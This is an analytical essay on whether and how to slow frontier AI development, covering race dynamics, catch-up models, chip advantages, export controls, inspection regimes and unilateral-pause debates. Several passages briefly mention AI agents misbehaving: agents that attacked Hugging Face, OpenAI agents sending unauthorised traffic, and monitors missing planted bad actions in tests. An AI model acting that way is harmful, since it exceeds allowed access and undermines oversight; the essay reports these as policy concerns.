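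The productivity of safety research may be easier to study than the risk of catastrophe. At the fitted value, a company that devotes the usual 5% of its computing power to safety halves the danger from a given model about every eight months. At the minimum of 0.57, halving the danger takes 14 months. Evaluators could keep an old model unchanged and measure how quickly new safeguards reduce the share of its planted bad actions that monitors miss. They could then test the same safeguards on a newer model to see how much of the improvement carries over.

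Missed bad actions in a test are only a rough stand-in for catastrophes, and safeguards may work worse against dangers that nobody thought to test. The results would still be better than a guess. If the share of missed actions took two years to halve, a regulator would have good reason not to promise both Gan's ceiling and Gan's deadline.

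## Whether a limit would hand the lead to rivals

Gan's 12-month deadline represented the time a rival would need to catch up. The fear of being overtaken is probably the most common objection to limiting AI development, and both companies and countries raise it.

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors with better models, and then staff who want to work on the best ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic thought a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but that if one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. The company that stopped would also lose influence. Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that others have to match, which works better if Anthropic is ahead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

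A country that slows down alone may lose a lead that its government considers vital. According to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

### The choice as a game

Suppose two equally matched companies, A and B, each decide whether to keep to a limit or race. If both keep to it, each is worth 10. A company that races alone takes 4 from the other. Each company that races also lowers the value of both by 3, because racing makes a catastrophe more likely. The numbers are invented, and A's result is listed first.

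| | B keeps to the limit | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the limit | 10, 10 | 3, 11 |
| A races | 11, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by racing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and end up with 4, although they could have had 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A company gains by racing because it takes more from its rival (4) than it loses through the extra danger (3). Different facts would change the choice. In each pair below, the first number applies if B keeps to the limit and the second if B races.

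| What changes | A races | A keeps to the limit | Better for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 or 4 | 10 or 3 | Race |
| Each racing company costs both of them 5 | 9 or 0 | 10 or 1 | Keep to the limit |
| Racing alone takes only 2 from the rival | 9 or 4 | 10 or 5 | Keep to the limit |
| Racing alone takes 7 from the rival | 14 or 4 | 10 or 0 | Race |
| A regulator fines racing companies 5 and catches half of them | 8.5 or 1.5 | 10 or 3 | Keep to the limit |

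Whether a company races depends on the danger, the advantage from racing and the chance of getting caught. With a fine of 5, the regulator would have to catch more than one in five racing companies to deter racing. Companies also disagree about the danger, so one may see a dilemma where another sees a good reason to stop. The same table applies to two countries, except that no regulator has authority over them.

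### How long the lead is

By Amodei's account, only a few months usually separate the leading US companies from one another, and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains why a country six months behind would need twelve months, rather than six, to catch up with a leader that has stopped advancing. It supposes that the follower gets much of its progress from copying, which becomes less useful as the gap closes because there is less left to copy.

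A simplified version of Gan's model shows how this works. Suppose the leader gains 1 point of capability a month and is 6 points ahead. The follower also gains 1 point a month, of which 0.81 comes from copying and 0.19 from its own research. If copying falls in proportion to the gap, the time it takes to catch a halted leader is

(6 / 0.81) × ln(1 / 0.19) ≈ 12.3 months.

If the leader slows down instead of stopping, the follower slows down too, but the gap narrows over a year or two.

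| Leader's speed | Gap once it settles | Time to catch up if the leader then stops |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 points | 12.3 months |
| Half | 2.3 points | 7.2 months |
| A quarter | 0.4 points | 2 months |
| Below 0.19 | None, since the follower overtakes | |

A leader could therefore halve its speed and stay in front, but it would have less room to stop later. In Gan's full model, the follower's research also speeds up as it gets more chips, so the leader's position is less secure than in the table.

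### Do rivals depend on copying?

Supporters of a unilateral slowdown often argue that it would slow rivals too, since they would have fewer new ideas and models to imitate. The 81% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Gan didn't measure it. It is the amount of copying needed to reconcile a six-month gap with a twelve-month catch-up, and both figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements.

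China's models are a better test. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The best models whose weights anyone can download are now Chinese, though they are some months behind the best American models overall.

Copying could explain rivals' fast progress towards the frontier. Anthropic said in July that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If so, they would find it harder to pull ahead than to catch up. But Anthropic was asking for tighter export controls at the time, which gave it a reason to emphasise copying.

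Capable Chinese models also weaken the argument, because their developers can use them to speed up research. If the follower's own work supplied half of its progress instead of 19%, it would catch a halted leader in about eight months, and a leader at half speed would eventually lose its whole lead. The argument therefore shows that rivals wouldn't gain a month for every month the leader waited, but not that the leader could wait for years.

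A slowdown by one developer alone can even make the world less safe. In Gan's scenario, the follower races while the leader adopts either a ceiling on monthly risk or a minimum age for models that do AI research. Both rules reduce the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the chance that somebody does. They slow the leader late, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability, and Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's.

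### The lead in chips

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the American lead of a few months matters less than the country's computing power, which is about nine times China's. A leading US company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that, at equal capability, this advantage makes the US company's research about 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of 3.5.

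This affects how much a cap on research compute would slow a company relative to its rivals. Suppose the Chinese company has 1 unit of computing power and uses 66% of it for capability research, while the US company has 3.5 units and obeys Larsen and Dean's 15% cap. The Chinese company then has 0.66 units for research and the US company has 0.53. By the same square-root rule, the US company would still work at about 89% of its rival's speed.

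China could reduce this advantage by pooling its chips, an objection Parrack considers. If three such Chinese companies combined their chips, the US company's advantage would fall from 3.5:1 to about 1.2:1, and under the cap the US company would work at about half their speed. A US cap might then have to be looser, unless American companies pooled some of their research.

Chips are also useful outside research. If China put half its computing power into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5. It could then run 17 times as much AI in its economy and armed forces, even with models no better than China's. This advantage should reassure officials who worry about losing a narrow lead, but it wouldn't help much if one side developed AI so capable that the quantity each side could run no longer mattered.

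Parrack adds that a lead in capability is smaller than it looks if China can steal it. China could erase most of the lead at once by copying a model's weights, and no US company is on track to be able to stop a determined state from doing so. A slowdown might therefore protect the lead better than faster development would, if companies used the time to improve their security.

Developing AI quickly also causes delays. By October 2026, OpenAI had lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and had notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. But avoiding accidents of this size couldn't make up for the time lost in a slowdown of several years.

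### Investors and chip makers

A slowdown might also drive away investors, who might not come back. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and many of these commitments run for years. The paper argues that this money was committed in the expectation of rapid development and keeps the companies from slowing down, and that a company that paused alone could lose years of work without making the world safer.

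A company with such commitments has to keep earning. But a limit on research needn't stop it from selling access to its existing models, and Larsen and Dean's plan would give it more computing power to do so. It would also still have its chips when faster development resumed. Investors' confidence is harder to recover. Those who had paid for rapid growth might refuse to fund the next round, especially if a foreign competitor had overtaken the company. This risk is a better argument against a long unilateral pause than against a modest limit that applies to everyone.

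Nvidia opposed the call to slow down. Parekh (2026), who shares Nvidia's view, notes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Jensen Huang dissented two days before Amodei's essay came out. Nvidia could lose chip sales in a slowdown and would suffer from tighter controls on sales to China, but these interests don't make Huang wrong. At the White House later that month, Huang said that "trust and innovation are not in conflict". That is true of many safeguards, but it doesn't address the harder case where the next model is ready before the safeguards are.

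### Making the limit apply to every US company

In the table, a penalty for racing changes the outcome for everyone. A government can impose such a penalty, but competition law makes it hard for companies to arrange one among themselves. Amodei seems to have had this obstacle in mind in September.

An exemption from competition law would let a handful of companies lawfully agree on when to release models, but they might also use their meetings to act as a cartel, protecting prices or keeping out newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

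The companies don't need a broad antitrust exemption to get a limit. Congress could pass a limit, and the companies may lobby for it together. Until then, officials could run the talks, publish what was agreed and keep prices and customers off the agenda. Each company can also slow down by itself, but it then risks handing the lead to rivals.

The Trump administration chose something much weaker. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

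The Accord relies on companies to police themselves. It sets no limit on the pace of development, so Nvidia could sign it without changing its position. It also has no penalty, so a company that gains from racing, as in the table, would still gain under the Accord. But it vaguely mentions future laws or regulations, and a company that has publicly endorsed outside evaluators will find it awkward to oppose a law requiring them. Amodei called the Accord only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

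### Export controls and Beijing's objection

Amodei wants the US to lengthen its lead over China before giving up some of it. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he imagined the US being two years ahead and using six months of that to make its systems safe. He has more recently estimated the lead at six to twelve months, so a six-month delay would use up at least half of it and possibly all.

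In his September essay he therefore asked the US government to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres outside China. Anthropic has separately argued that democracies' main task is to avoid wasting their advantage in computing power.

In the simplified model, if the leader stops when it is 6 points ahead, the follower needs 12.3 months to catch up. Halving the follower's own research speed raises this to 16.7 months, and halving the rate at which it copies raises it to 16.9. The two delays are similar, and copying doesn't depend only on chips, so better security and measures against distillation matter about as much as export controls.

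China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days, Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to TechRadar.

Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the US and the world, and was asking for measures to prevent it. A proposal to slow down together while keeping China behind can easily look to Beijing like a way for the US to win the race. China would also gain less than the US from an agreement that froze the present gap, so it would need more persuading to join. These reasons for reluctance don't show that the danger is invented, and a rogue swarm of agents would harm China too, whoever had built it.

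Chip controls give the US more time if talks fail, but they also make it harder for the talks to succeed. The US could reduce this tradeoff by offering to relax some controls in return for verified limits. Selling the chips before reaching a deal would give up both the time and the bargaining power.

### What the US and China have agreed

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House described nearly the same deal, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that the American text called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

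An incident channel would help if agents like those that attacked Hugging Face crossed a border, because the other government might otherwise mistake the attack for a deliberate one. But the September agreement doesn't require either country to slow down, and it gives neither any new way to check what the other is building.

### Checking on a rival

Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic wrote in June that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, as Gizmodo reported. An agreement would therefore need some way to alert others if a company broke it.

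AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a low-tech method called whole-lab inspection:

- American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies. They can question staff and read, but not alter, messages, code and records of computing jobs.
- They use AI agents to search this material for signs of forbidden research, and look most closely at the jobs using the most computing power.
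- To find secret projects, they compare the chips that manufacturers have sold with the chips that companies declare. Satellite images and electricity use provide a further check.

Few companies make advanced chips, so counting the chips is more practical than it sounds. Chips that a country bought before the agreement would be harder to trace, and so would small projects that improved algorithms without much computing power.

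One objection to inspections is that they would let rival countries learn each other's secrets. AI Frontiers replies that determined states can steal most of them anyway. This is a fair reply as long as security remains poor, and it also weakens the objection that a limit would give up the lead, since a lead that China can steal isn't worth much. A country that secured its companies would have more to lose by letting inspectors in.

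### Why time runs out

Gan points out that if both countries pause capability research but keep buying chips, a country that cheats could move faster the longer the pause lasts. The other country would then have less time to notice the cheating and restart its own research before it loses its position.

In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months at the start of the pause to reach the frozen frontier in secret, but only 5.74 months two years later. As this catch-up time gets shorter, deterring cheating requires more monitoring. Each country will pay for monitoring only up to the value it gets from cooperating. In the example, that value covers enough monitoring as long as catching up takes at least 6.89 months, and the catch-up time falls below that 18.9 months into the pause.

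| Conditions | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would pause frontier development for 60 months, from 2035 to 2040, so it would need much better terms than any of these. Rivals with similar computing power would have even less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up from six months behind in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

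Gan chose the values that each country places on winning and on avoiding catastrophe, so the model's dates are not forecasts. The model also leaves out the damage that inspections might do to a country's security. But its main point is convincing and suggests a remedy. If growing computing power shortens the time to respond, an agreement that limits research should also limit the growth in chips, which inspectors would have to count anyway.

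Lifland thinks the US should pause first, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The US could wait for an answer only as long as its lead allowed. Even with a full year, it would have to negotiate quickly, because nuclear arms agreements often took several years.

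### Should a company stop alone?

The same question divides people who agree that AI is dangerous. In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, an essay opposing the strategy "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He supports a global pause, but if that fails, he wants to leave room for what he calls plan C, in which careful companies get as far ahead as they can, use their lead to make their AI safer, and release it just before less careful companies catch up.

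Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to racing. He compares it to the openly nationalist argument that the good side must build powerful AI first. He writes that this plan has a more thoughtful tone, but that a company following either one would do almost the same thing. Amodei denies that his own strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

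Plan C also requires a long enough lead. In Gan's scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety could halve the danger from a given model about every 2.9 months. A three-month lead over other US companies would allow one halving, and a year's lead over China about four. Bringing the final model under Gan's risk ceiling took nearly six halvings. So even under fairly favourable assumptions, the careful company would probably have to release its AI before it met that ceiling, and it would have sped up the race to gain its lead.

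Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that resigning publicly draws attention to the danger. Mowshowitz adds that the two sides differ less in practice than they appear to, since Alexander also wants a global pause.

A pause that the company can end is easier to defend. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a leading company stop capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. In the first payoff table, a company that pauses while the other races gets 3 per round instead of 4, a loss of 1. If the other company then joins for one round, each gets 10 instead of 4, a gain of 6. The pause is therefore worth trying if the chance that the other company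 joins is above one in six. If joint restraint would last five rounds, the threshold falls to one in thirty.

The true cost could be higher, because customers who leave may not return. The company would also have to say in advance how long it would wait and what rivals would have to do to count as following. Otherwise the pause could continue indefinitely, or the company could abandon it as soon as it became expensive, as Anthropic did with its earlier commitment before ever using it.

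Alexander might prefer a company to promise to pause only if others do, but Irving doubts that this is easier to arrange. Such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do, whereas rivals can see when a company has stopped. A short pause with a public end date therefore seems better than an indefinite pause or another conditional promise. It would also be more likely to succeed when researchers at several companies already want to slow down, as they did in the summer of 2026.

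A company that won't risk even that can still make stopping easier. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every company to publish who inside it can say no, who outside checks its decisions, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An answer has to include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a way of stopping that somebody has used or tested. If the method is untested, the company should say so.

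They also want companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long to check it. Checking can take longer than companies expect. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from agents in May 2026, but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July.

Publishing these answers requires no agreement with rivals and reveals little that would help them, so the objection about losing the lead hardly applies. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that it wouldn't slow anyone down, but they see it as a first step towards a contract that lets an outsider stop the company, and then a law that also applies to its competitors.
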